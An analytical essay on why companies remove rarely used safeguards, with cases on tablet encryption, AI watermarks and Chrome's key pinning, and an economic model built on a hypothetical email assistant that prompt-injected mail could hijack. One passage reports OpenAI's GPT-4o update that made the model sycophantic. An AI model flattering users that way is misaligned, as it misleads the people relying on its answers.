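# When low-usage safety features get cut from AI products

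## What counts as a low-usage safety feature

In the autumn of 2015, Amazon released a new operating system for its Fire tablets that removed the option to encrypt their contents, which prevents anyone without the password from reading them. The removal came to light the following March. Reuters' *Amazon Torches Encryption Feature in Fire Tablet* (2016) quoted a spokeswoman's emailed explanation: "It was a feature few customers were actually using."

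Encryption of this kind is a safeguard, meaning a product feature meant to prevent, limit, detect or reveal harm. It stops a thief from reading the owner's mail. An audit log records who or what took each action and when, which lets someone work out afterwards what happened but doesn't prevent it. AI products have introduced their own safeguards: signs that a picture or text came from a machine, displays of what an AI agent (a program that carries out a multi-step task for a user) is doing, and strict modes that remove some functions to reduce risk.

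The usage rate of a safeguard is the share of a group of users who turn it on or open it. The rate depends heavily on which group it covers and how users get the feature. A default is the setting a user gets without choosing. An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on.

In October 2026 OpenAI made one safeguard automatic for some users and optional for others. The safeguard is an invisible watermark, a signal in the text that software can detect but readers do not notice. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex apply it to text in the EU, while developers who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface have to opt in, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. The usage rate should end up close to 100% among ChatGPT's European users and will probably be far lower among developers, but neither rate will measure how many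 people want a watermark.

A safeguard can also cause friction, meaning delay, clutter, lost function or annoyance. Friction gives a product team a reason to cut a feature even when it costs almost nothing to run. On a phone, every button takes room from another, and *User Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps* (2023) cites earlier research in which 44.79% of developers gave a better user experience as a reason for deleting functions. The team feels the friction directly, but some of the protection may go to people who never bought the product, so the company's interest and the public's can differ.

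### Three reasons for low use

A safeguard can have a low usage rate because few people need it, because few people can find or get it, or because it works without anyone touching it. People keep smoke alarms installed, for example, even though nobody uses them daily.

Suppose 50,000 of a product's ten million users, or 0.5%, use a certain safeguard.

Suppose 50,000 people turn on a safety feature, and they are among only 60,000 who face the danger it guards against. The feature then reaches five in six of the people who need it, which is an excellent result, and the share of all users who turned it on is close to irrelevant. Before removing it, the company would want to know how badly those people would fare without it and whether they have anywhere else to go.

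Or the danger may be common, but the company offers the option only in countries where a million of its users live. The rate among people who could have it is then 5%, and even that depends on how deep in the settings the switch is. In this case, the low usage is mostly a result of the company's own design. Sifaoui (2026) makes this argument in *Built to fail* about the encrypted chats that Instagram dropped in May 2026, calling their low adoption "an expected outcome of design choices". A company can test such a claim fairly easily by moving the switch somewhere visible, or turning it on for a random group of users, and seeing how many keep it.

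The 50,000 could instead be administrators who opened an audit log last year, while the log recorded the actions of all ten million users. The 0.5% then counts inspections, which is a poor measure of the log's value, just as the number of people who pressed the test button is a poor measure of a smoke alarm's. Invisible watermarks are a more extreme example. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that readers will not be able to distinguish watermarked text from ordinary text, so the usage rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on how one defines use.

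Real features are harder to classify. Fire encryption was optional, so some owners may never have come across it, and others may have had nothing on their tablets worth encrypting. Once turned on, it worked without further attention. Amazon's phrase "few customers" doesn't distinguish between these cases, and SlashGear's *Amazon Fire Tablet Encryption To Return As Retailer Backtracks* noted that the company had not said how many had turned the option on.

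Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that use was low but made the opposite recommendation. According to Reuters, he argued that Amazon should make encryption the default because a tablet can hold information as sensitive as anything on a phone. That follows if use was low because owners had trouble finding the setting. The argument is weaker if most owners used their tablets for films and recipes, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without better data.

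### How product teams measure use

The simplest measure of usage is an event count, which goes up by one each time someone triggers a feature. Google's Chrome browser has an unusually well-documented system for counting usage because its engineers discuss removals in public. Most of what they count is web code that sites rely on, and only some of it relates to safety, but the same difficulties arise with AI products.

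Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a guide to judging changes that could break web pages. *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017) treats an effect on 0.1% of page visits as large and anything below about 0.00001% as trivial. Percentages between the two can still affect many people, because Chrome users view around 771 billion pages a month. A serious break on 0.0001% of those pages frustrates somebody every three seconds.

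A problem can look smaller or larger depending on the denominator. A typical page needs about 100 network requests, so a change that breaks one request in a million may break one page in 10,000. Averaging across different kinds of device can also make a problem look smaller. In *Web Feature Deprecation*, Mirian, Bhagat and colleagues (2019) examined 117 cases in which Chrome's developers deprecated a feature, meaning they announced that they no longer recommended it and would remove it. Across all platforms, usage of one of these features was well below Chrome's usual limit of 0.03% of page loads, but on Android phones and tablets alone the figure was 0.23%.

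Counters also miss whole groups of users. Chrome gets no counts from those who have switched off usage reporting, and Chromium's *UseCounter Wiki* warns that this can leave businesses underrepresented. An old type of pop-up dialog appeared on fewer than 0.006% of page views, yet Chromium records that removing it caused a lot of pain, particularly inside companies. Another feature, at 0.0000008%, still needed emergency repairs for the customers who depended on it. Since audit logs and administrator controls are largely for businesses, these counts probably understate their use more than that of most features.

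There may also be no usage history to consult. Mirian and colleagues found that engineers often add a counter only once they are thinking of removing the feature. This is a problem for safeguards, because a safeguard's value would show in the months around an incident, and those may have passed before anyone started counting.

Surveys can reach people whom usage counters miss, but the answers depend on whether a company asks its customers or the public. In April 2023, a survey commissioned by OpenAI found that people worldwide supported the idea of a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. The same month, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison (2024), who quotes these figures from the Wall Street Journal, concludes that a watermark from one vendor among many is both ineffective and a competitive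 disadvantage. Both surveys measured what people expect they would do, and users who say they would leave may not.

In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. These tests are good at detecting friction, which affects nearly everyone's behaviour within days, but poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose a safeguard spares one user in 100,000 from a serious loss each year. If the company removes it for 100,000 people for two weeks, the chance of seeing even one such loss is about 4%. The version without the safeguard will therefore look quicker, more popular and just as safe.

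OpenAI had a related problem with an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. According to the company, A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. People who enjoy flattery will rate it well, so the test counted the fault in the model's favour. This differs from missing a rare accident, because a larger test group would not have fixed it.

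A safeguard that matters only after an incident scores poorly on all of these measures. An encrypted tablet looks the same as an unencrypted one until somebody steals it. An audit log is useful after a break-in only if it was already running beforehand.

### Ways to cut a safeguard

Deletion is the easiest kind of cut to notice, and a company has gentler ways to get much of the same effect.

- It can delete the feature. Microsoft removed the privacy protection VPN, which hides a person's internet traffic from others on the network, from its consumer security app Defender, and explained that it routinely evaluates the "usage and effectiveness" of features. Low use is not the only reason companies give. Google closed its dark web report, which warned people when their details turned up in stolen data, after feedback that the report gave no helpful next steps, as BusinessGhana's *Google's dark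 web report feature will no longer be available* recounts. If that was accurate, it is a respectable reason to close something.
- It can switch the feature off by default. Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* describes this as the first stage of a removal: engineers disable the feature, leave a temporary way to turn it back on, and delete the code later. For anyone who never changes a setting, the loss comes at the first stage.
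- It can move the feature behind a menu, or somewhere harder to find than a menu. To get a visible mark on a picture made with ChatGPT, a user has to ask for one in the prompt, according to a help page from OpenAI. Someone who means to deceive people with the picture is not going to ask. (The company also embeds invisible marks, which need no request.)
- It can reserve the feature for a paid tier. Defender, with or without its VPN, requires a Microsoft 365 subscription, so every usage rate for it begins with people who already pay.
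- It can leave the feature out of a new product. Amazon's tablets lost encryption this way, through a new version of the system. A safeguard can also simply arrive late: OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced invisible watermarks for images in May 2026, and audio followed at the end of July.
- It can build the feature and never release it. In an August 2024 update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company disclosed that it had developed a watermark for text and was still weighing whether to use it. The method was highly accurate, but translating the text or rewording it with another model could defeat it, and OpenAI worried that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who write with AI. Those are serious objections. The company nonetheless extended its marking to text in the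 EU in October 2026, OpenAI states, to comply with the EU's AI Act.

Cutting a feature can also make people safer. Old code gives attackers more to attack, and in 25 of the 117 cases that Mirian and colleagues classified, Chrome's developers were dropping a feature because of a security flaw or concern. Chrome's published policy does not treat low use as a sufficient reason to remove a feature. Chrome for Developers gives the example of a feature that very few people use and that has better alternatives.

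### Which cuts leave a trace

The cases in the following sections are a biased sample because they all left a public record, whether a company notice, a spokesperson's explanation, or a complaint that reporters picked up. Companies that announce a removal usually give a reason, and "hardly anyone used it" is a convenient one. Amazon gave it again when it ended local processing of voice requests on Alexa speakers. Low use may well come up more often in the known cases than in decisions that never became public.

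Amazon had removed the encryption option from its Fire devices months before the public noticed. The news broke in the same week that Apple's fight with the FBI over a locked iPhone was being covered. Morris (2016) reported in *Amazon to Restore Fire Encryption After Just One Day of Scrutiny* that Amazon promised to bring encryption back a day after the news broke. In a quieter week, the story might have drawn little attention, and Amazon might not have reversed its decision.

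Feature removal is very common. *Recommending and Release Planning of User-Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps* (2024) cites a 2018 study of open-source Android apps in which 39.8% of a subset had lost parts of their interface in at least one release. That figure covers features of every sort, and nobody knows how many were safeguards. Removal can also come without warning. Mirian and colleagues cite research showing that developers of software libraries sometimes delete items they never marked as deprecated.

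An AI model may have no identifiable safety feature to remove. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions, each asked three times. It counted the answers that explicitly warned that the model was no substitute for a professional. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The researchers could not tell which design changes caused the decline.

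The size of that drop is somewhat uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, and advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so some of the missing warnings may have been replaced by milder ones. The companion figure for medical images, 1.05% in 2025, is also hard to reconcile with the rates of 26% to 69% in the same paper for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The decline on text questions matches the figures for individual models, though it took an experiment to detect.

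Cases where a company considered dropping a safeguard but kept it are even harder to find, because the company has no reason to announce them. Chrome is again an exception. Its engineers have to propose removals on a public mailing list, so outsiders can also count the proposals that fail. Chromium reports that between April 2013 and March 2017, reviewers analysed over 200 proposals for changes that might break websites and approved some version of about 85% of them. Amazon's tablets and OpenAI's chatbots have no such list, so outsiders can't calculate what share of their little-used safeguards survives.

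## Why a company's interest in a safeguard differs from the public's

A company deciding whether to keep a little-used safeguard can compare what it would save by cutting the feature with what it would lose. Counting the savings and losses of everyone affected can lead to the opposite conclusion, largely because much of the harm a safeguard prevents would have fallen on people other than the company.

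### Two tests for one feature

A simple model of the decision needs seven quantities.

- C is what the company would save each year by no longer maintaining the safeguard.
- F is the profit the company loses each year because the safeguard's friction drives customers away.
- R is the yearly profit from customers who would leave if the safeguard went.
- L is the damage from one incident of the kind the safeguard guards against, added up over everyone it hurts.
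- p is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the chance of such an incident in a given year.
- s is the company's own bill for an incident, as a share of L.
- U is whatever users get from the safeguard besides protection. An audit log may also help them find ordinary bugs, for example.

Keeping the safeguard benefits the company if R + s·p·L > C + F, and benefits the public if U + p·L > C + F.

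The public's test omits R to avoid counting a benefit twice. Customers who leave take their money to another company, so the first company's lost revenue is not a loss to the public. The public does lose whatever made those customers want the safeguard, but U and p·L already include that. U excludes protection for the same reason, since p·L already includes protection for users, the company and strangers.

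F fits the public's test less well because it measures lost profit, which is only a proxy for the time and patience that friction takes from users. When people switch to an equally good rival over a small annoyance, the company loses all their business but they lose almost nothing. F also misses the annoyance of people who stay. The model uses the same figure for both tests despite this error. Audit logs seldom prevent incidents, so for them p·L has to be reinterpreted as the damage people avoid by catching a break-in sooner.

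Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that handles email for small businesses. When the assistant is about to send an invoice to a new address, a safeguard holds the message until the user approves it. Only 1% of customers have an invoice held in a typical year, so the feature looks barely used.

The check guards against an attack in which instructions hidden in incoming email take over thousands of assistants and make them send false invoices. It lowers the yearly chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%. An attack would do $100 million of damage, mostly to the people who pay the invoices, and the company expects to bear 10% of it. The check also catches some honest mistakes, which is worth $100,000 to users. Maintaining it costs $400,000 a year. It also slows outgoing mail, and impatient customers take $200,000 of profit elsewhere, but other customers worth $250,000 would leave if the check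 were removed.

Keeping the check is worth $450,000 a year to the company, made up of $250,000 in retained customers and $200,000 from 10% of 2% of $100 million. The check costs $600,000 a year, so the company gains $150,000 a year by cutting it. For the public, the check is worth $100,000 plus 2% of $100 million, or $2.1 million a year. Cutting it leaves the public $1.5 million a year worse off after counting the $600,000 the company saves.

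Fairly modest changes would reverse the company's decision.

| Change | Company's yearly gain from the check | Company's yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450,000 | $600,000 | Cut |
| A $10 million fine after any attack | $650,000 | $600,000 | Keep |
| A buyer worth $300,000 a year insists on the check | $750,000 | $600,000 | Keep |
| Engineers reduce the friction cost to $40,000 | $450,000 | $440,000 | Keep |

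The check makes the company 2 percentage points less likely to pay the $10 million fine, which lowers its expected cost by $200,000. If the fine applied only to companies without the check, adding the check would lower that expected cost by $300,000, or 3% of $10 million. But such a threat works only on a company that could pay. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can't lose more than that, however large the damage or the fine.

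In response to the large buyer, the company might keep the check for everyone or only for that buyer. Of the three changes, only reducing friction improves the check itself, and it raises the public's yearly gain from $1.5 million to $1.66 million.

If the check lowered the chance of an attack by only 0.2 percentage points, it would prevent $200,000 of expected damage, and removing it would be justified under both the company's test and the public's.

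### Customers who would leave

R counts only customers who would leave if the safeguard were cut, so someone who values it but would stay adds nothing to R. The economist Michael Spence analysed the general problem in 1975, for a monopoly that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. The price reflects how much an improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one on the point of leaving, but not how much it is worth to everyone else.

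Suppose nine in ten customers would pay $20 a year for a safeguard, and the tenth, who is close to leaving, would pay nothing. The average customer values the safeguard at $18, but if the company raises its price by even $1 to fund it, the tenth customer leaves. The company may therefore spend too little on the safeguard. If the customers close to leaving are unusually nervous, it may instead spend too much on whatever reassures them.

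Customers with a lot invested in a product are especially unlikely to leave over one missing feature. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used this and other ideas from economics in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to explain why so much software was insecure. He pointed out that software users are often locked in because switching is expensive. He also argued that a company trying to establish a platform needs outside developers more than it needs security. Compulsory security makes the developers' work harder, which makes the platform less valuable while the company is racing to win the market. In the model's terms, a platform has a high F when it is young and a low R once its customers are locked in.

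Customers can also value safety highly but be unable to recognise it. Anderson borrowed an argument that the economist George Akerlof made about used cars in 1970. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price no owner of a good car will sell. Buyers notice that every car on offer is bad, and the price falls to $1,000. If customers can't distinguish a well-protected product from a badly protected one, they won't pay extra for protection, and a company that cuts it will keep most of its customers.

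Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this, arguing that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers. It cites research that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned. Nearly every company surveyed rated its security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Those companies were buying and running the controls, so the finding is better evidence of ignorance among buyers than among sellers, and the post concedes that the finding doesn't settle the dispute. The dispute affects the remedy, because a rule that makes sellers disclose p would help if they know it, but otherwise somebody has to measure it first.

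Independent testing is the usual answer, but Anderson found a problem with that too. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government itself tested the products it meant to rely on. Later schemes had the vendor choose and pay the tester, which gave vendors a reason to shop around for whoever would ask the fewest questions.

When a company's product lacks a safeguard, a rival that offers it may still not advertise the difference. Gabaix and Laibson (2005) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, using a theory about add-ons whose price buyers overlook, such as printer ink. Suppose a company sells printers at a $20 loss and recovers the money through expensive ink. A rival sells its printer at cost, sells fairly priced ink, and runs advertisements warning customers about the expensive ink. Customers who see the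 advertisements can save $20 by buying the first company's printer and getting their ink elsewhere, so the rival has paid to educate people who then buy from its competitor. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it arises when the add-on has a close substitute.

The theory applies only partly to safeguards. If a rival warned that the email assistant no longer checked invoices, careful customers could keep the assistant and check their invoices by hand, so the rival would gain little from the warning. But that works only where users can protect themselves with little effort or expense, and the strangers who receive false invoices didn't choose the assistant.

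### Who pays when something goes wrong

The strongest real example in Anderson's paper of how liability for fraud affects security comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security than the European banks.

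The American banks' experience complicates the model a little. Bearing a larger share of the losses (a higher s) made them choose better protection, which turned out to be cheaper. A company that bears more of the loss might therefore drop an expensive safeguard that does little and put the money into something more effective. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks differed in other ways, but the mechanism is plausible and the difference was in the direction economists would expect.

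Some safeguards protect people who neither use nor buy the product, which economists would call a positive externality, or spillover benefit. In 2000 the economist Hal Varian considered attacks in which criminals take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. In Anderson's retelling, a computer owner might happily spend $100 on software for their own protection, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop the computer from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes a similar argument by Camp and Wolfram, who compared an insecure computer to a coal fire because part of the harm from each falls on the neighbours. They proposed tradable permits for vulnerabilities, like those for carbon emissions.

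Varian suggested charging the costs of a flood of malicious traffic to the operators of the networks it came from, since they could supply protection themselves or press their customers to install it. This would make whoever can prevent the damage bear more of its cost. For an AI product, that would often be the company running it, because users cannot inspect or change most of the system.

### What product teams get rewarded for

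In the model so far, the company is a single decision-maker. In practice, a product team often decides, and it can cut a safeguard that the company would be better off keeping.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker gets a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. In the main version of the model, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on any other, so a bonus for one task draws hours away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and writing, and factory workers paid by the piece may neglect their machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

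Product teams are measured on sign-ups and clicks, not on preventing rare incidents. In the email assistant example with the $10 million fine, the check gains the company $650,000 a year and costs $600,000. A team with no reason to care about incidents counts only the $250,000 from customers who would leave without the check. Because that is less than $600,000, the team cuts the check, even though keeping it would benefit the company.

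Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are weaker bonuses, restrictions on what workers may do, and separate jobs for tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure. A company could apply the last remedy by giving safeguards to a team that isn't judged on growth. That would protect the time people spend on safety, but it wouldn't settle a dispute with the growth team over the same screen, because the theory doesn't include workers who improve their own results by deleting another's work. A restriction, such as requiring the safety team's consent for removals, deals with that problem more directly.

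*Recommending and Release Planning of User-Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps* reports a survey by Maleknaz Nayebi and colleagues of 141 people who build or manage software. Asked in an open question what influences a decision to remove a feature, 64.5% mentioned maintenance and bugs, 61% user feedback, 52.5% usability and 36.2% performance. Adoption came fifth, at 26.2%, so low use is a common reason for removal but far from the main one. Only four people (2.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. The researchers grouped the answers into ten categories, none of which was harm to users or anyone else.

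The absence of harm from the list suggests that it is not a standard consideration. The metrics respondents used for release decisions also suggest this, since they relied most often on click rates, subscriptions, new users and reviews. But they were thinking about app features in general, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they might still consider harm when removing a safeguard.

Reviews are a poor guide to R. After removing a feature, 78.7% of the developers often or always monitored what reviewers wrote. But in a separate survey of 297 app users, only about 17% said they sometimes or often left a review after a feature disappeared, while 63.7% at least sometimes looked for another app. Many of the customers a company loses this way would leave without explaining why. People don't reliably remember what they do, but the gap is large. About a third of the users also said they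 rarely or never noticed removals.

Nayebi and colleagues also built Radiation, a tool that recommends features for deletion based on how many app reviews concern a feature, how negative they are, and whether they mention uninstalling the app or wanting a refund. Tested against the history of 115 apps, it had an average F-score of 74%. The F-score combines the share of its recommendations that were right with the share of real deletions it found. Using such a tool on safeguards would be risky because reviewers complain about friction, and people who are protected by a safeguard but have never used the app don't review it.

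In a test with 42 users, the features that the tool wrongly recommended for deletion were still unpopular on average in 13 of 16 apps, but their developers had kept them. The researchers suggest that an unpopular feature may need repair, or that the developers had business reasons that don't appear in reviews.

### Safeguards for those who pay

A company can sometimes earn more from a safeguard by withholding it. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, studied manufacturers that make some of their products worse so that they can charge different customers different prices. University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes how IBM, in 1990, sold a cheaper version of a laser printer that was the same machine with chips added to halve its speed. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives the example of Sharp, which made a cheaper version of a DVD player by hiding one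 of the controls.

Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling a version with a feature removed can leave everybody better off, even though it seems wasteful. In an invented example, 100 businesses would each pay $100 for a program with an audit log and $60 for one without, while 100 households would each pay $40 with the log and $35 without. Extra copies cost nothing. If the company can sell only the full program, it charges $100, earns $10,000 from businesses, and sells nothing to households. Charging everyone $40 would bring in only $8,000. If it can also sell a version without the log, it can charge households $34 for that version and businesses $73 for the full one. It then earns $10,700, each business saves $27, and each household gets a program for $1 less than it was willing to pay.

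This result may not hold for a safeguard, because leaving one out can harm people other than the buyers and the seller. The cheaper version creates $35 of value per household, split among the buyers and the seller. If each household without the log costs other people more than $35 a year, the public would be better off without the cheaper version. The result also depends on buyers knowing what the cheaper version lacks, and buyers of security often don't.

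Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, adapt the theory to software. Making a car with fewer features saves money, but once a company has written the best version of a program, it can copy or degrade that version at almost no cost. In their model, it is efficient to give everyone the best version, but a monopolist gives some buyers a degraded one and invests too little in the best.

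Banning degraded versions gets the full product to more buyers but gives the company less reason to make it good. Competition has a similar mixed effect. It pushes the price of anything a rival can also supply down to zero, so more people get the full product, but the best product on the market is worse than a monopolist's would be. This suggests that a paid safeguard would become free once competitors could match it. Quality in the model is a single scale that every buyer can see, though, so the model applies better to a visible tool for administrators than to a hidden defence.

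When a company restricts a safeguard to its expensive plan, as Microsoft did with some of its cloud audit logs, it still pays most of the cost of maintaining the safeguard, so that cost explains little about the cut. Including the remaining customers may add storage or support costs, but the main reason to withhold the feature is that people will pay to get it back.

### When removal makes people safer

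The model assumes that p is positive, but a safeguard can also add risk because it is software, and software has flaws. It may need access to sensitive data, and an audit log can itself be worth stealing. If a safeguard prevents a 2% yearly chance of an incident but its own code creates a 3% yearly chance of an equally bad one, p is minus one percentage point. Everyone is then better off without the safeguard unless its other benefits are large.

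The best measurements of this trade-off concern web browsers. In *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017) tried to find which browser functions have risks that outweigh their benefits. They grouped 1,392 functions that websites can use in Firefox into 74 standards, each a set of related functions such as those for 3D graphics or sound.

To measure the benefit of each web standard, researchers chose up to 40 popular sites that used it. Two students visited every site with Firefox in its normal state and did as much there as they could in a minute. They then switched off that one standard and tried to do the same things. If they couldn't, the site counted as broken. The students worked separately, spent more than 500 hours on 1,684 pairings of site and standard, and agreed almost 97% of the time. For over 60% of the standards, switching them off made no noticeable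 difference.

The researchers measured each standard's danger by counting past vulnerabilities in the public catalogue of software flaws, published attacks, and lines of code that existed only to support the standard. WebGL, the 3D graphics standard, had accounted for 22 serious vulnerabilities since 2010, and fewer than 1% of sites needed it.

Snyder and colleagues then tested two sets of restrictions on 330 sites. Blocking 15 standards cut off access to code linked to 52% of the past vulnerabilities they had traced to the standards. It broke 7.14% of popular sites and 3.87% of less popular ones. Blocking 45 standards raised the share of vulnerabilities to 71.9% but broke 15.71% of popular sites and 11.61% of the others. The smaller set thus provided most of the security gain while breaking less than half as many sites.

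These figures are a good reason to switch off rarely needed code, with some limits. Past flaws don't perfectly predict future ones, and the students never logged in, so they would have missed functions such as video chat. The researchers also blocked functions rather than deleting them, and people could turn them back on for sites they trusted. YouTube worked again under the longer list of restrictions once the researchers restored three standards.

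They also left one standard alone in both sets, Web Crypto, which gives websites cryptographic tools. Some sites use it to generate random numbers for security. Under the researchers' blocking method, a site could receive an empty value instead of a random number and carry on without an error. The page would look normal but be less safe, so the researchers were right to make an exception.

High usage can also make a feature seem more worth keeping than it is. About 2,300 of the 10,000 most popular sites used a function that reports a device's battery level, yet switching it off broke none of the sites the students tried. Mozilla removed it from Firefox after researchers showed that it could help track people.

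Upkeep strengthens the case for removal. Engineers who maintain a weak safeguard could be building a better one, so the fair comparison is often with the best alternative use of their time. Friction can also reduce p. If an irritating check drives people to a rival with no checks, the public loses some of the protection the check was meant to provide. A company that cares about safety can make these arguments for removal, but it needs some evidence about p.

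### Predictions for the cases

If the model is roughly right, real cases should show the following patterns.

1. Companies should reverse a removal when R or s jumps, whether or not usage has changed. Amazon's quick reversal on tablet encryption fits, since owners had no time to change their habits. A safeguard that returned because more people had started using it would count against this prediction.
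2. Safeguards that mainly protect strangers should fare worse than those that protect paying customers, unless a law adds a penalty. A mark on an AI-made picture mostly helps the people who see it, while encryption helps the person who owns the device.
3. Where a group of well-funded customers wants a safeguard, the company should charge for it before it considers deleting it. The feature should then become free when rivals offer the same thing or when an incident makes charging for it embarrassing.
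4. Of two safeguards that protect people equally well, the one that users notice less should last longer. Companies should also try to reduce friction when a buyer or a law prevents them from removing the feature altogether.
5. A justified removal should come with evidence that p had fallen. Attackers may have found a way around the safeguard, for instance, or something better may have replaced it. If the company can point only to low use, the removal may still have been right, but outsiders have little reason to assume so.
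6. A safeguard with few users, noticeable friction, no demanding buyer and no law behind it should disappear. If many such features survive for years, the model is missing something important, such as the convictions of the people who built them.

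## Key pinning, Token Binding and EMET: three protections that were removed

Engineers at Google and Microsoft have removed three well-known security features and explained their reasons in public, where critics could reply. Google's Chrome browser had two of them, HTTP Public Key Pinning, which guarded against forged website certificates, and Token Binding, which guarded against stolen login cookies. The third, Microsoft's EMET, made Windows programs harder to attack. Readers can use the public record to check what users had instead on the day each protection was removed.

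### Chrome's removal process

Each removal notice on blink-dev, Chrome's public mailing list, follows a template with headings for the motive, the position of other browsers, alternatives for web developers, the risk of breaking sites, and usage counts. Senior engineers known as API owners then discuss it, and the removal goes ahead if three of them approve. According to Medley's *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67*, Chrome then warns web developers whose pages use the feature, and its engineers watch usage and delete the feature as the numbers fall.

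Usage counts help the engineers estimate how many pages a removal would break. That makes sense for an ordinary function, because pages that depend on it stop working without it. But if Chrome removes a safeguard that blocks bad connections, every page that loaded before still loads, along with a few that shouldn't. The removal will therefore look almost risk-free under the template's compatibility heading, however much protection users lose.

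### How key pinning worked

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to verify that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. A certificate authority vouches for this by signing a certificate that ties the key to the bank's domain name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. An attacker who breaks into or tricks one authority can get a certificate for a bank that has never dealt with that authority, then impersonate the bank and read its customers' traffic.

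HTTP Public Key Pinning, or HPKP, let a site reduce the number of authorities it had to rely on.

1. The bank chooses one or more keys from its certificate chain, which is the series of certificates leading from its own up to the authority's.
2. Its server sends browsers the fingerprints of those keys, along with an expiry time of, say, 60 days. The browser stores, or "pins", them.
3. On each visit during those 60 days, the browser checks that the site's certificate chain contains at least one pinned key.
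4. If it doesn't, the browser refuses to connect, even if a trusted authority signed the certificate.

The same rule can lock out the bank's own customers. Suppose the bank loses its pinned keys when a server fails, or moves to a new authority without checking its pins. Its new certificate is genuine, but browsers that visited in the past 60 days refuse it. The bank can't send them a corrected list, because it would have to send the list over the connection they are refusing. It has to wait for the pins to expire, though new visitors can still connect because their browsers have no pins stored.

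An attacker could also do this on purpose, even to a site that had never used HPKP. Someone who briefly took over a website could pin keys that only they held and demand a ransom for them. Even if the owner recovered the server within hours, recent visitors might be unable to reach the site for months.

### Why Chrome dropped key pinning

On 27 October 2017, *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) proposed removing HPKP from Chrome. It cited an August 2016 count in which 375 of the million most popular websites, about 0.04%, used pinning. Another 76 used a version that only reported problems. Chrome's own counters also suggested very little use.

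The count was 14 months old and came from a scan of popular public sites. It therefore missed private networks, such as a company's internal systems, where one critic on the mailing list saw much of pinning's value. Low use was only one of Palmer's reasons for removal. Even careful site owners had trouble choosing keys that would work for every visitor, because devices differ in which authorities they trust and authorities change how they sign certificates. He also cited the risks of lockout and hostile pinning, though he knew of no confirmed or even rumoured case of hostile pinning.

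The count came from Scott Helme, a security researcher who had built free tools for pinning and spent much time helping site owners use it. He guessed that adoption stayed low because a mistake could do irreparable damage to a site. By the time of Chrome's notice, he no longer thought HPKP could realistically be saved. Phillip Hallam-Baker, who thought pinning's replacement fell short, gave a similar explanation on the list, saying that for most sites, going offline is a far bigger worry than losing confidentiality. The low count was therefore informative, because many site owners who wanted protection from forged certificates had good reason to avoid pinning.

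Other critics thought Chrome was giving up too early. One argued that a feature like this might need 10 or 15 years to catch on, and that the internet would be in trouble if engineers had abandoned IPv6, its newer addressing system, after two years of slow adoption. Ryan Lester of Cyph, an encrypted messaging service, objected to judging pinning by its usage. He wrote that it was for the small group of sites with a particular need for confidentiality, so nobody should have expected many sites to use it.

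Lester suggested keeping pinning for sites whose certificate authority had confirmed that the owner understood the danger. Palmer replied that this wouldn't make pins reliable, since even an authority might struggle to predict which keys would work in every browser. I find Palmer's argument stronger, because a warning doesn't help site owners who can't know which choice is safe.

Palmer wrote in the notice that no website would stop working. Cyph's engineers replied that theirs would, because they had built a security feature on pinning's lockout behaviour. Palmer tested the site in Safari, which had never supported the HPKP header, and it still loaded. It would also keep working in Chrome, but without the extra protection.

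The third approval came on 16 November 2017, twenty days after the notice. According to Medley's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72*, Chrome's engineers first planned to remove HPKP in version 67, then in version 69, and finally removed it in version 72. That version came out in January 2019.

### Certificate Transparency and the Expect-CT header

Chrome's engineers offered Certificate Transparency as the replacement for key pinning. Public logs list the certificates authorities issue, and a browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate without proof of logging. A site's owner or a monitoring service watches the logs for certificates the owner never requested and asks the authority to revoke them.

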